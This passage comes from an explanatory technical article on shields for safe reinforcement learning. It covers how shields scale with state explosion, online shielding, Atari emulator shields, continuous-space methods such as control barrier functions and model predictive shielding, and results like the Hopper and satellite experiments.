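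The researchers measured this delay in six environments, with safety limits between 0.1% and 5%. In one of them, the agent had to get past lava on a 20-by-20 grid where 4% of moves went in a random direction. An agent without a shield quickly learned to walk straight towards the goal. That route was too risky for the 1% limit, so the shielded agent had to find a bridge and took much longer to learn. It still reached nearly the maximum reward, and no environment required more than 100,000 training steps. The shield kept the agent within the limit throughout training in all six environments. Two standard methods without a shield also seemed to learn the safety limit, but neither earned a good reward in every environment.

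*Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) places this shield in a wider family of methods that add a budget to the agent's state. Sauté RL (2022), an earlier method in this family, subtracts the costs the agent has actually incurred from the budget and aims never to exceed it. The 2025 shield lets the agent divide a probability among possible futures, so it can accept a large risk in one future in exchange for a small risk in another.

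#### Budgets without a model

Newer methods try to stay within the budget without knowing the probabilities. *ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) replaces the calculated values β with a neural network's estimates. Its budget limits the expected total cost of a run, where costs represent unsafe events and later costs count for less. If the agent's plan would exceed the budget, the shield mixes in the action that looks safest, with just enough probability to bring the plan back within the budget.

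The guarantee depends on the network's accuracy. For a budget d, the expected cost is at most

d + 2Δ / (1 − γ),

where Δ is the network's largest error over all states and actions, and γ is the discount factor for costs. With γ = 0.99 and an error of only 0.1, the second term is 20. In most of the experiments, the budget itself was 10, so even a small error would allow three times the intended cost. The researchers also proved that the shield preserves the best achievable reward only for deterministic environments, in which there is no chance to divide the budget over.

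The results were much better than this worst case. On six simulated robot tasks with three training runs each, *ProSh* was mostly safe during training, with occasional small violations. The only other method that was consistently safe earned less reward in most tasks. But an engineer cannot determine Δ from these results, because it depends on the worst error in any state, including those the robot has never visited.

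*RECREG* (2026) also learns what is safe instead of calculating it. It trains one policy for the task and a second, the backup controller, only to avoid unsafe states. The task policy may act as long as the backup could still keep the risk within the limit. As the backup improves, the set of actions the shield allows approaches the largest set it can certify as safe. Early in training, however, the backup is still poor, and the shield may wrongly allow unsafe actions.

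## How large an environment can a shield be computed for?

Computing a shield from a model requires going through the model state by state, which a shield that learns what is safe never has to do. The number of states can be enormous. The tank's game had 602 positions, but the game for a robot that shares a small room with three moving objects can have hundreds of millions.

### A fast algorithm on a huge graph

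The backward search for dangerous positions takes time proportional to the size of the game graph, but the number of states in that graph grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe a state. Thirty yes-or-no variables already give more than a billion states (2³⁰). This is why *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020) says that the computation needed to build a shield in advance grows exponentially.

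The 15-by-9 grid world of Alshiekh and colleagues shows how quickly this happens. It has 135 cells and one obstacle that circles the centre, and computing its shield took 0.6 seconds. Suppose that three obstacles could instead move anywhere, independently of each other. The robot and the obstacles could then occupy 135⁴ = 332,150,625 combinations of positions. If each of the four can move in four directions, there are also up to 4⁴ = 256 joint moves from each combination. The table shows how long a computer would need to look at every transition once, at 100 million transitions per second:

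| Obstacles | Combinations of positions | Transitions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18,225 | 291,600 | 0.003 seconds |
| 2 | 2.5 million | 157 million | 1.6 seconds |
| 3 | 332 million | 85 billion | 14 minutes |
| 4 | 45 billion | 46 trillion | 5.3 days |
| 5 | 6.1 trillion | 25 quadrillion | 7.9 years |

Each obstacle multiplies the time by 135 × 4 = 540, so a computer 540 times as fast could handle just one more obstacle.

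The safety rule also adds states. In a second grid world from Alshiekh and colleagues, the robot was not allowed to stay on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps. A shield for this rule has to record whether the robot has spent zero, one or two steps in a row on a bomb, which could triple the 332 million combinations to about a billion. A timer that counts to 30 could multiply the original number by 30.

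Researchers call this growth "state explosion." It also affects methods that divide continuous variables into a grid, and *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) still lists it as a limitation of its own method.

### Leaving out what does not affect safety

The main way to keep the abstraction small is to drop every feature that is irrelevant to safety. The tank's abstraction leaves out the heater, and a drone's shield can ignore the temperature and the drone's destination. The agent still observes these features and learns from them.

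In the earlier Pac-Man example, leaving out the dots that Pac-Man collects makes the model far smaller. Jansen and colleagues estimate that a full model of one of their larger mazes has about 10⁵⁰ states, compared with about 10¹² without the dots.

This works only if the dropped feature does not affect the danger. If the ghosts moved faster as the dots disappeared, engineers would have to either keep a count of the dots, which enlarges the model, or assume that the ghosts always move at top speed, which makes the shield more cautious. Könighofer and colleagues warn that such caution can make shields too restrictive in complex environments, where earlier work relied on coarse abstractions.

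Dropping features also helps little when safety depends on everything nearby. Pac-Man's remaining 10¹² states mainly describe the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts, all of which a shield needs to prevent collisions. A shield for a car at a busy junction can ignore the colour of other cars but not their positions or speeds. With 100 possible positions and 5 speeds for each road user, five road users have 500⁵, or about 31 trillion, joint states.

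*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* says, citing Jansen and colleagues, that current methods can handle environments with "billions of states", but adds that real applications may need far more. However, the software Jansen and colleagues used solved a very large number of separate problems with roughly a million states each, and never analysed billions of states at once.

Pranger and Könighofer, who also co-wrote the article, are more cautious about their own software in 2026. They say it is restricted to "small state spaces" because it lists every state individually. They plan to add symbolic methods, which describe large sets of states with compact formulas.

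### Splitting the problem into pieces

Jansen and colleagues used several shortcuts to make the Pac-Man computation feasible. They looked only 10 steps ahead, which also let them ignore distant ghosts. If Pac-Man and the ghosts move one cell per step, a ghost more than 20 cells away cannot catch Pac-Man within 10 steps, so ignoring it adds no error beyond that of the short horizon.

They also analysed each decision separately, using only the part of the model that the game could reach within the horizon. This is possible because their δ-shield never blocks the safest action. Whatever it blocks in one state, the lowest achievable risk in every other state stays the same. The pieces need little memory, and several processors can work on them in parallel. On a single processor core, the computation took this long:

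| Maze | Ghosts | Separate analyses | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 5,912 | 10 minutes |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 5,841 | 18 minutes |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 51,732 | 1 hour |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 269,426 | 5.5 hours |

Each analysis took between 0.07 and 0.18 seconds on average. It was no slower with four ghosts than with one because of another shortcut, which was to calculate the risk from each ghost separately and combine the results. In the grid example above, this would replace one model of 332 million combinations with three models of 18,225 each. If the risk of a collision is 10% with one ghost and 20% with another, the combined risk is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 28%.

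That formula assumes the collisions are independent. Each separate calculation also assumes that Pac-Man can do whatever best avoids that one ghost. Suppose Pac-Man is in a corridor and a ghost approaches from each end. Pac-Man could escape either ghost by running towards the other, so the separate risks, and therefore the combined risk, may be close to zero even though Pac-Man is trapped. So even with a longer horizon, the shield might not prevent the encirclements described earlier.

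A second study saved time by shielding only some decisions. The agent was a fork-lift that carried packages to the exit of a warehouse while other fork-lifts did the same. Some corridors were too narrow for two vehicles to pass, and the area near the exit was the most crowded. The fork-lift completed 16% of its training episodes successfully without a shield, 31% with a shield at the two crossings closest to the exit, and 71% with a shield at the closest eight. Shielding more places made little difference. This approach requires someone to know where the danger is concentrated, and it leaves the agent unprotected everywhere else.

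### Computing the shield while the agent acts

Most of the states in a large model never occur in practice. Könighofer and colleagues therefore proposed online shielding in 2020, which analyses only the situations that the agent is about to face. It suits agents that don't have to decide at every step. A service robot in a corridor, for example, has nothing to decide until it reaches the next crossing, and the shield can use that time:

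1. When the robot enters a corridor, the shield works out where the other moving agents could be by the time the robot reaches the end.
2. From each of these situations, it builds a small model of everything that could happen in the next h steps.
3. For each corridor the robot could take next, it calculates the lowest achievable risk of a collision within those steps.
4. When the robot arrives, the shield blocks the corridors that are too risky.

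If another agent makes a decision in the meantime and enough time remains, the shield can repeat the calculation with fewer possibilities to consider.

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) tests the method on a two-player version of Snake. Each player steers a snake through a maze and tries to eat all the apples of its colour first or to cut off the opponent. The shield must prevent the agent's snake from running into itself or the other snake. With a horizon of up to 17 steps, all calculations took less than a second. With 20 steps, the slowest took about 3 seconds, and with nearly 30 steps, the average exceeded 10 seconds.

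The time grows exponentially with the horizon. Könighofer and colleagues put the number of states in each small model at no more than the order of

h · l^(n₁ + n₂),

where l is the length of the snakes, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of crossings that the two snakes can reach within h steps. With a length of 10, a horizon of 15 and three crossings each, this gives 15 million states. With four crossings each, it gives 1.5 billion. The size of the whole maze does not appear in the formula. Online shielding thus makes large maps affordable, but it doesn't make it cheap to look far ahead. More snakes would also add more factors.

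The method has no guaranteed maximum computing time, so an agent that reaches a crossing before the calculation is finished needs a safe way to wait. A factory robot can usually stop, but an aircraft in flight can't. The method also works poorly for agents that must decide at every step, because they have hardly any time between decisions and even the small models become too large.

#### Why the shield has to keep running

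With a shield that had a horizon of 15 steps, a simple learning agent in Snake never lost a training game through a collision. After training, it won 96 of 100 games with the shield still on, while an agent that trained and played without a shield won 54.

Könighofer and colleagues also tested whether penalties for blocked actions can teach an agent to manage without its shield. Their "informed" shields deduct 100 points for every action they block. They trained a neural network for 270,000 steps under each of four conditions and rewarded it for cutting off its opponent, which requires risky manoeuvres. They then let each agent play 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 games with a strict one:

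| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Ordinary shield | 698 | 906 |
| Informed shield, 1% risk limit | 776 | 919 |
| Informed shield, 50% risk limit | 741 | 925 |

The penalties helped, but the agent trained without any shield still performed best without one. The researchers suggest this may be because an unshielded agent receives its penalty right after the move that causes the crash. An informed shield penalises moves that might lead to a crash several steps later, and that connection is harder to learn.

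With the shield on, all four agents did about equally well and lost only when the opponent finished its apples first. An operator therefore has to allow for the shield's computing time whenever the agent is in use.

### Searching a simulator instead of a model

Online shielding still needs a description of the environment to build its small models. *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2021) uses the game emulator directly instead. An Atari 2600 console has 128 bytes of memory, which can hold about 10³⁰⁸ different combinations of values. That is too many to list, but the emulator can calculate what follows from any one of them.

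The shield first simulates the agent's plan for the next H steps. If the plan breaks no rules, the agent goes ahead. Otherwise, the shield rewinds the simulation and tries other actions, in the agent's order of preference, until it finds one that the agent can follow with H safe steps. If none exists, the shield lets the agent take its original action.

With 18 possible actions at each step, a shield that checks H steps ahead has up to 18ᴴ action sequences to check. That is 5,832 sequences for three steps, 1.9 million for five and 3.6 trillion for ten. The shield rarely has to check them all because the agent's own plan is usually safe, but the worst case limits how many steps ahead it can check.

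To test the shield, the researchers wrote 43 safety rules for about 30 games. They first ran seven trained agents without a shield, each from 30 different starting points. All seven agents broke 24 of the rules at least once, and only four rules were never broken. Some of the broken rules were easy to follow. In Assault, the player's gun overheats if it fires too often, and the player can always prevent this by not firing.

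Looking three steps ahead was enough to enforce the easy rules, which are broken only by recent mistakes. But with a five-step shield, one of the two agents tested still broke 26 of the 43 rules in every run, and the other broke 21. In Bowling, for example, a player who misses all the pins made the mistake hundreds of frames earlier, when releasing the ball. Looking even 100 steps ahead would involve about 10¹²⁵ possible action sequences.

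The method also depends on the Atari emulator giving the same result whenever the same actions are taken from the same state, and on being able to rewind it. In an environment with chance events, the shield would have to check several outcomes of every action, and a robot in a real building can't go back and try another move. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023) replaces the emulator with a learned model of the game and adds neural networks that estimate danger beyond the simulated steps. Its guarantees are approximate because they depend on how accurate the model and the networks are.

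### Who writes the model?

Even when a model is small enough to solve, someone has to build it. According to Pranger and Könighofer, for a typical environment an engineer decides which features matter for safety and uses PRISM, a specialised modelling language that few people in reinforcement learning know, to describe how they change. The engineer also needs a translation function that turns each observation into a state of the model. For the tank, it would convert the gauge reading into one of 100 one-litre bands. A mistake in this function can be as dangerous as one in the model, because the shield then looks up the wrong state.

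Jansen and colleagues reduced this work by learning the ghosts' behaviour from observations in small mazes. They recorded only the ghost's position and the direction and approximate distance to Pac-Man. They could then reuse the learned behaviour in larger mazes, provided nothing else affected how the ghosts moved.

Politowicz, Mazumder and Liu (2024), in *Safety through Permissibility*, object to the computing time and human effort that shields require. They propose a shield that needs no model and no computation in advance. The user specifies which actions are unsafe or pointless in which states, and so has to do by hand what the safety game does automatically. For the tank, someone would have to work out that the valve must not open above 93 litres or close below 4. That is easy for one valve, but much harder when several moving objects and timers interact. If the user overlooks a dangerous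 action, the shield doesn't block it.

Pranger and Könighofer automated the modelling for one family of environments, the small grid worlds in MiniGrid, a popular library for training agents. Their extension, MiniGridSafe, adds slippery tiles, controls that sometimes repeat an action, and other characters that follow a list of tasks, such as "go to this cell" or "follow the red agent". The PRISM model is generated from the same definition as the environment, so the two agree and the user doesn't need to write a translation function. A second program, TempestPy, computes the shield and connects it to standard training software.

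Pranger and Könighofer tested this on the two grids described at the start, with five training runs for each setting. On the grid with lava, the agent had a 10% chance of slipping on certain tiles. With shields that limited risk to 1% or 0.1%, it earned high rewards early in training and had only a few accidents. On the grid with a patrolling adversary, the shield allowed no risk and was built for the worst moves the adversary could make, although the adversary actually followed a fixed route. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal and consistently avoided capture. These grids are small, so the results show that the software works and is convenient to use, but they don't show that it can handle large environments.

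A real warehouse, like the real water tank, has no such definition to translate, so someone has to measure the building and find out how its vehicles behave. Even a complete program may not be enough. The rules of an Atari game, for example, are hard to extract from its machine code. Giacobbe and colleagues had difficulty locating even simple facts in the console's memory, so they wrote their own rules in terms of the score, the number of lives and the pixels on the screen. They report that the rules based on pixels took by far the most work and were the most prone to mistakes.

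Pranger and Könighofer plan to write similar translators for other libraries, including Isaac Lab, which simulates robots. A translator for robots would also have to turn continuous positions and speeds into a finite number of states.

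## Why are robots with continuous states and actions harder still?

The water tank's game has 602 positions because its engineers measured the water in one-litre bands. A robot's location, speed and motor torque are real numbers, so its game has infinitely many positions. A computer can't list them, and a backward search for the dangerous ones might never end.

Dividing each variable into intervals, as the tank's engineers did, gives a grid of cells that the algorithm can treat as states, but it also leads to the state explosion described in the previous section. A quadrotor, a drone with four propellers, needs 12 variables: three each for position, orientation, velocity and rotation speed. With 100 intervals per variable, the grid has 100¹² = 10²⁴ cells. At one byte per cell, storing the grid would fill a trillion one-terabyte drives. With 10 intervals per variable, there are only 10¹² cells,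 but coarse cells cause a different problem.

### How a grid exaggerates danger

A cell contains infinitely many states, and the shield has to protect the robot in all of them. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) therefore treats one cell as leading to another if at least one state in the first can reach at least one state in the second. The safety game then works as before.

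A car driving towards a wall at speed v, with a braking deceleration of a = 5 m/s², has a stopping distance of v²/2a, which is 40 metres at 20 m/s. If a cell covers all speeds from 20 to 25 m/s, the shield has to use the stopping distance for 25 m/s, which is 62.5 metres. A car at 20 m/s then has to start braking 22.5 metres too early.

The error also builds up over time, because the grid records which cell the car is in but not where in the cell. Suppose the shield makes a decision every 0.1 seconds, so full braking lowers the speed by 0.5 m/s per step. If the speed cells are 1 m/s wide, a car in the cell from 20 to 21 m/s ends the step somewhere between 19.5 and 20.5 m/s. Part of that range lies in the original cell, so the opponent in the safety game can keep the car in that cell at every step. The brakes therefore never slow the car down in this game, and the shield treats every moving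 car as unable to avoid the wall, however far away it is.

Speed cells of 0.5 m/s fix this, since each step of braking then takes the car down by one cell. (The grid also needs a separate cell for a car that has stopped.) The distance cells cause a similar error. If they are 2 metres wide and the car rolls forward by 10 centimetres, it may cross into the next cell, and the game then has to assume that it is at the near edge of that cell. Each step can therefore cost 2 metres. For a car at 20 m/s, the results are:

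| Width of distance cells | Distance below which a crash counts as unavoidable | Cells for a 200-metre road and speeds up to 40 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Exact calculation | 40 m | – |
| 0.1 m | 44.1 m | 160,000 |
| 0.5 m | 52.5 m | 32,000 |
| 1 m | 63 m | 16,000 |
| 2 m | 84 m | 8,000 |

In the thesis *Shielded AI for Hybrid Systems*, Brorholt (2022) also found that shields became more pessimistic as the cells got coarser, until no action counted as safe from the starting state. Finer cells need more memory, so Brorholt recommends the technique mainly for systems with few dimensions.

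Better coordinates can reduce the number of cells. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (2024) replaces the height of a bouncing ball with its mechanical energy, which stays constant while the ball is in the air. The resulting shield had a similar shape to one computed on a much finer grid of heights and speeds. For the car, the useful coordinate is d − v²/2a, where d is the distance to the wall. This is the distance that would remain after braking fully to a stop, so it doesn't change during full braking and the error no longer builds up. But someone has to find such a quantity for each system, and a robot arm or a walking robot may have none this simple.

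### Sampling what each cell can lead to

To build the game, an algorithm also has to work out where the robot could end up starting from any point in a cell. This is especially hard for hybrid systems, which combine smooth motion with sudden changes, as when a ball falls and then bounces. No algorithm can solve this problem for all hybrid systems.

Brorholt and colleagues used the bouncing ball as their main example. Every 0.1 seconds, a player may hit the ball, but the hit has an effect only if the ball is at least 4 metres above the ground. The ball loses a random 3% to 15% of its speed at each bounce, and the player has to keep it bouncing with as few hits as possible. An agent trained with a penalty of 1,000 for letting the ball stop bouncing needed about 48 hits in two minutes, but its strategy was not safe.

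To build a shield by sampling, the researchers simulated every action from evenly spaced points in each cell and recorded which cells the ball reached. This took 19 minutes. A method that calculates the reachable cells with a guarantee took 41 hours, even though the ball's state has only two dimensions.

Sampling can miss a transition, which can make an unsafe action look safe. Brorholt and colleagues therefore claim only statistical safety, which they confirmed by simulating the shielded agents. They also found that agents did better when the shield was in place during training than when it was added afterwards.

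*Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) turns the method into an automatic tool. The tool places n sample points along each of k dimensions, so each cell needs nᵏ points. With four points per dimension, that is 16 for the two-dimensional ball but almost 17 million for a 12-dimensional quadrotor. The tool handles random events by repeating each simulation a chosen number of times, which can miss rare outcomes.

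The user also has to make two choices that affect safety. The first is which variables to leave out of the grid. The tool gives these a fixed value, so the shield may be unsound if one of them matters. The second is how to treat states outside the grid. By default, the tool reports an error if the system reaches one, but the user can declare them all safe. The shield then stops protecting the system once it leaves the grid, much as the classical shield does when the environment departs from its model. If the user declares those states unsafe instead, the shield forbids hitting a ball that is already moving very fast.

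### When no safe action is left

A shield computed by solving a safety game is realizable, meaning it always leaves the agent at least one allowed action. A shield that only checks each action against a list of rules may block every action in some states.

Suppose the car's shield checks only whether the next action would make the car hit the wall. At 20 m/s, the car travels 2 metres per step, so the shield detects no problem until the wall is about 2 metres away. It then searches for a braking force that avoids the crash and finds none, because the crash was already unavoidable when the car was 40 metres from the wall.

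Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2025), in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, designed a way to make sure that a shield always has a safe action available. They write the safety rules in an extension of LTL that can compare real numbers. Before deployment, a program checks whether, for every possible observation and every possible state of the shield's memory, some action satisfies all the rules. If not, the engineers have to change the rules. While the robot is running, the shield lets safe actions through and replaces unsafe ones, if possible with the closest safe action.

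The check might never finish for general rules of this kind, so Kim and colleagues allow only rules whose future values follow from the current state and the chosen action. This requires known, deterministic dynamics for everything the rules cover.

They tested the shield on a simulated robot that has to reach a target among unknown obstacles. The robot measures distances in 23 directions with lidar, a laser sensor. One set of rules prevents collisions, for example by forbidding a right turn if certain readings are below a threshold. A second set stops the robot from going back and forth in front of an obstacle. The shield stores the robot's recent positions and actions, sorts the actions into groups, and blocks any action from a group that the robot recently tried in the same place.

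Together, the rules can block everything. The researchers ran 500 episodes for each of nine settings and counted those in which the shield found no allowed action:

| Steps remembered | 3 groups of actions | 5 groups | 30 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 0 | 0 |
| 13 | 288 | 6 | 0 |
| 100 | 336 | 30 | 0 |

With 100 steps and 30 groups, the shield never failed in the tests, but the formal check showed that it could. This is probably because a robot stuck in one place can try all 30 groups within 100 steps, after which the shield blocks every action. Such a failure is too rare to show up in 500 episodes.

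With a setting that had passed the check, the shield cut a well-trained agent's collision rate from 3% to zero and raised its success rate from 87% to 92%. The researchers also withheld the lidar data from an agent but not from its shield. Without the shield, this agent crashed in 78% of episodes. With the collision rules alone, it never crashed but reached the target only 40% of the time, because it often got stuck. The full shield raised the success rate to 69%, but about 1% of episodes then ended in a collision. Kim and colleagues attribute these collisions to obstacles that the lidar did not detect, and expect more beams to prevent them. The proof does not rule out such collisions because it covers only the rules, which are based only on what the sensor measures.

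This robot was also easier to protect than a car. Each action moves it by a chosen distance, which can be zero, so it can always stop at once and the rules need to cover only the next step. For a car, the rules would have to include the stopping distance.

### Computing the safe set

The continuous counterpart of the winning region is the set of all states from which the robot can stay safe forever. For the car, these are the states where d − v²/2a is at least zero.

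Hamilton-Jacobi reachability generalises this formula. It assigns each state a value, the smallest safety margin that the robot can still guarantee against the worst disturbance. The shield lets the agent act freely while the value is positive and takes over when it reaches zero. The method can handle complicated dynamics and obstacles of any shape, provided the dynamics and the limits of the disturbances are known. But most robots have no simple formula like the car's, so a computer has to solve a differential equation numerically, and the computation required again grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

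Set-based reachability searches for a simpler shape inside the safe set rather than the whole set. The shape, such as a polytope (a shape with flat faces), must be one in which a known controller can keep the robot forever. To check an action, the shield computes a set that contains every state the action could lead to under bounded disturbances. If this set lies inside the shape, the action is safe. The calculation may overestimate where the robot could go, which makes the shield more cautious but not less safe.

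#### Finding the nearest safe action

If an action fails the check, the shield can look for the safe action closest to it, which researchers call action projection. One way to define the safe actions uses a control barrier function h, a safety margin that is positive inside the safe set. The shield requires

dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The margin may shrink quickly while it is large, but must stop shrinking when it reaches zero.

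For the car, take h = d − v²/2a and α(h) = h per second. If the car brakes at rate u, the margin changes at the rate −v(1 − u/a), so the condition becomes

u ≥ a(1 − h/v).

At 20 m/s and 60 metres from the wall, h is 20 metres and the car may coast. At 50 metres, h is 10 metres and the car has to brake at 2.5 m/s² or more, half its maximum. At 40 metres, it has to brake fully. If the agent chooses 1 m/s² of braking at 50 metres, the shield raises this to 2.5. The calculation is fast if the action enters the equations of motion linearly, but finding a suitable h can be difficult, especially if obstacles move.

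#### Replacement, projection or masking?

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) compares projection with action replacement, as in an ordinary post-shield, and action masking, as in a pre-shield. With continuous actions, masking rescales the agent's whole range of actions to fit the safe range. For example, if the car can brake at 0 to 5 m/s² and only 2.5 to 5 is safe, a choice of 2 becomes 3.5.

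The researchers ran every configuration five times on two simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, which has two dimensions, and stabilising a quadrotor that moves only in a vertical plane, which has six. All the provably safe methods prevented every violation, while the ordinary agents still broke the rules after their rewards had stopped improving. The safe agents earned about as much reward as the ordinary ones and needed about as many training steps or fewer to learn.

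Replacement gave the best and most stable results on the quadrotor, and by the end of training the shield hardly ever had to intervene. Projection was less reliable because small rounding errors sometimes left the optimiser without a valid solution, so projection needed a backup controller anyway. Masking worked well with a short list of actions but can be very restrictive with continuous ones. It approximates the safe actions by a separate interval for each motor, which fits badly if one motor's safe range depends on the other's action.

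The study also tested the advice to credit the reward to the replacement action. Doing so made training worse and less stable for PPO, a common algorithm that learns from the actions of its current policy, and brought no improvement for two algorithms that can also learn from other actions. Adding a penalty whenever the shield intervened usually helped.

These two tasks have few dimensions, and the researchers linearized the quadrotor's equations around the hovering position. The algorithm that computes the safe set can in theory handle up to 20 dimensions, but the shields needed a list of the set's flat faces, which takes too long to produce for larger systems.

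### Relying on a backup controller

Model predictive shielding avoids computing a large safe set. It needs only a backup controller and a small set of states in which this controller can keep the robot safe forever, called an invariant set. At every step, the shield works as follows:

1. It predicts the state after the agent's proposed action.
2. From there, it simulates the backup controller for up to N steps.
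3. If the robot stays safe and reaches the invariant set, the agent's action goes ahead. Otherwise, the backup controller takes over immediately.

For the car, the backup controller is full braking, and the invariant set contains all stopped cars. If the car is moving at 20 m/s and is 45 metres from the wall, the agent may coast for another step, because the car will then be 43 metres away and needs 40 metres to stop. At 41 metres, coasting would leave only 39 metres, so the shield brakes.

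The robot can always return to the invariant set. It starts there, and the shield allows an action only if the backup controller can still bring the robot back afterwards. If the next action fails this test, the backup controller follows the route that the shield has already checked.

The computation needed for a simulation grows with N, but not exponentially with the number of dimensions. However, the method was designed for known, deterministic dynamics. With random disturbances, a single simulation is little evidence that an action is safe. To show with 99% confidence that the risk is at most ε, the shield needs about ln(100)/ln(1/(1 − ε)) simulations without a failure. For a risk of 1 in 10,000, that is about 46,000 simulations for every action.

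#### Replacing samples with uncertainty tubes

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* extends this approach to unknown dynamics. It uses statistical models called Gaussian processes, each of which predicts one dimension of the state. The uncertainty of each prediction is small near past observations and grows further away.

Instead of simulating thousands of paths, the shield calculates how the uncertainty spreads as the backup controller acts. For each future step t, this gives a mean μ(t), a covariance matrix Σ(t) and an ellipsoid that should contain the true state:

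E(t) = { x : (x − μ(t))ᵀ Σ(t)⁻¹ (x − μ(t)) ≤ z² }.

The ellipsoids form a tube around the predicted path. The default value of z is 3.82, which corresponds to a risk of about 1 in 10,000. The agent keeps control only if every ellipsoid lies in the safe region and the last one lies in the invariant set.

For a simple limit on one variable, the shield checks that the mean plus or minus z standard deviations stays within that limit. In one task, a cart balances a pole that must not tilt by more than 0.2095 radians, or 12 degrees. If the predicted tilt is 0.15 radians with a standard deviation of 0.01, the tube extends to 0.188, which is acceptable. If the standard deviation is 0.02, the tube extends to 0.226, and the backup controller takes over. The same action may pass later in training, when the model has more data.

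The proof adds up the risks of all steps. With a risk of 1 in 10,000 per step, an episode of 200 steps has at least a 98% chance of being safe, and one of 1,000 steps at least a 90% chance. The proof assumes that the dynamics are smooth, that the models' error bounds are correct and that the predictions are close to normally distributed. The last assumption held only partly in the researchers' own analysis. For tasks with obstacles, all predictions 12 or more steps ahead failed a statistical test of normality, though the researchers' approximate sampling method may partly explain this.

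The dynamics are also "unknown" only in a limited sense. The agent learns them, but the method takes a backup controller and its invariant set as given, so someone must already know enough about the dynamics to verify a controller. For most tasks, the researchers computed the controller and the set from the true equations of motion.

The experiments covered ten tasks, with five training runs each. The researchers compared their shield with dynamic model predictive shielding, which received the exact dynamics and faced no noise, and with CPO and PPO-Lag, two algorithms that try to limit violations on average. These are four of the results at the end of training, with the share of safe runs in brackets where it was below 100%:

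| Task | Gaussian process shield | Dynamic model predictive shield | CPO | PPO-Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole and move at a target speed | 30.7 | 65.1 | 152.0 (98.0%) | 171.0 (81.1%) |
| Drive an underpowered car up a hill | 91.3 | 81.2 | −30.4 (99.5%) | 73.2 (88.4%) |
| Steer around an obstacle | 22.9 | 20.2 | 15.3 (93.9%) | 34.2 (0%) |
| Hopper | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,005 (97.6%) | 624 (0%) |

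The Gaussian process shield did not prevent every violation early in training, but it was perfectly safe by the end. In seven of the ten tasks, it earned or tied for the highest reward among the perfectly safe methods. But safety greatly reduced the reward in the first task, where the agent earned less than a fifth of what PPO-Lag did.

As with other shields, the trained policies were still unsafe without the shield. In the obstacle tasks, the backup controller slows the robot to a stop, as the car's does. A walking or hopping robot has no such simple way to reach safety.

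#### The robot that never hopped

Hopper is a standard test in which a simulated one-legged robot has to hop forward without falling. Its state has 11 dimensions, and the agent controls three joints. The robot earns one point for every step it stays upright, plus a bonus for moving forward. An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps.

The shield kept the Hopper robot upright in every run, but it intervened at every step, so the learned policy never controlled the robot. The robot scored exactly 1,000 points, all for staying upright and none for moving forward, and an untrained network would have scored the same. The result shows that the backup controller can keep Hopper standing, but not that an agent can learn to hop safely under this shield.

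The cause was the invariant set, which was tiny compared with the range of movements in a hop. The researchers designed the backup controller for small deviations from a standing position, then looked for the largest ellipsoid of states around that position in which it worked. They doubled the ellipsoid's size parameter at each attempt, and the check failed after three successful expansions. From almost any state outside the final set, the shield could not confirm that the robot would return to it, so the backup controller stayed in charge.

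The set was not proved safe either. The researchers tested each ellipsoid with 256 simulated runs. Even if all 256 runs succeed, the failure rate could still be as high as 1.4% (using the zero-count formula from the section on unknown dynamics), but the theorem assumes that the controller never leaves the set.

A better prediction model would not have solved this problem. A hopping robot repeatedly leaves the ground and lands, so it passes through states in which it cannot simply stop. The shield would need a backup controller that can land safely from the middle of a hop, and a much larger set of states from which that controller provably works. The researchers call verifying such sets an open challenge and suggest learning better backup controllers.

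### Building the grid from data

In *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics*, Reed and Lahijanian (2024) don't need a backup controller. They learn the dynamics with Gaussian processes whose inputs first pass through a neural network, then divide the state space into a grid. For each cell and action, they calculate upper and lower bounds on the probability of reaching every other cell. This gives an interval MDP whose intervals account for errors in the learned model, random noise and the size of the cells, instead of being estimated by counting transitions. The method requires a finite list of actions, a limit on the noise and a known bound on how irregular the dynamics can be.

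The shield then removes every action that could lead to a violation with a probability of 5% or more, assuming the agent always takes the most dangerous of the remaining actions. This prevents small risks from adding up unnoticed, as they can with the δ-shield. Reed and Lahijanian call the result maximally permissive, although it can't be in the sense that Heck and colleagues ruled out. In the coin example, the algorithm would block both fatal actions, even though the 50% limit would allow one of them.

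In a two-dimensional test system, the shield prevented every violation in 1,000-step simulations from a million random starting states. Building the grid model took about 16 minutes, and computing the shield from it took less than a second.

The harder test was a satellite that observes the Earth. The shield has to keep the satellite's battery above 20% and its reaction wheels, which turn the satellite, below a maximum speed. The agent chooses among 35 modes, such as pointing at the sun to charge or photographing a target. The researchers described the satellite with six variables and collected 125,000 samples for each mode from a detailed simulator. Building the model took 17 hours and produced 51,450 states, or only about six intervals per variable.

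With this grid, the shield could guarantee safety only for the next two one-minute steps, and only from 59.6% of the states. In 20.4% of the states, it could not verify any action. When the researchers required safety at all times, the algorithm found no safe action in any state. They suspect that six variables were too few. For example, the model included the speed of the reaction wheels but not their direction of spin. Adding a seventh variable at the same resolution would make the grid about six times as large.

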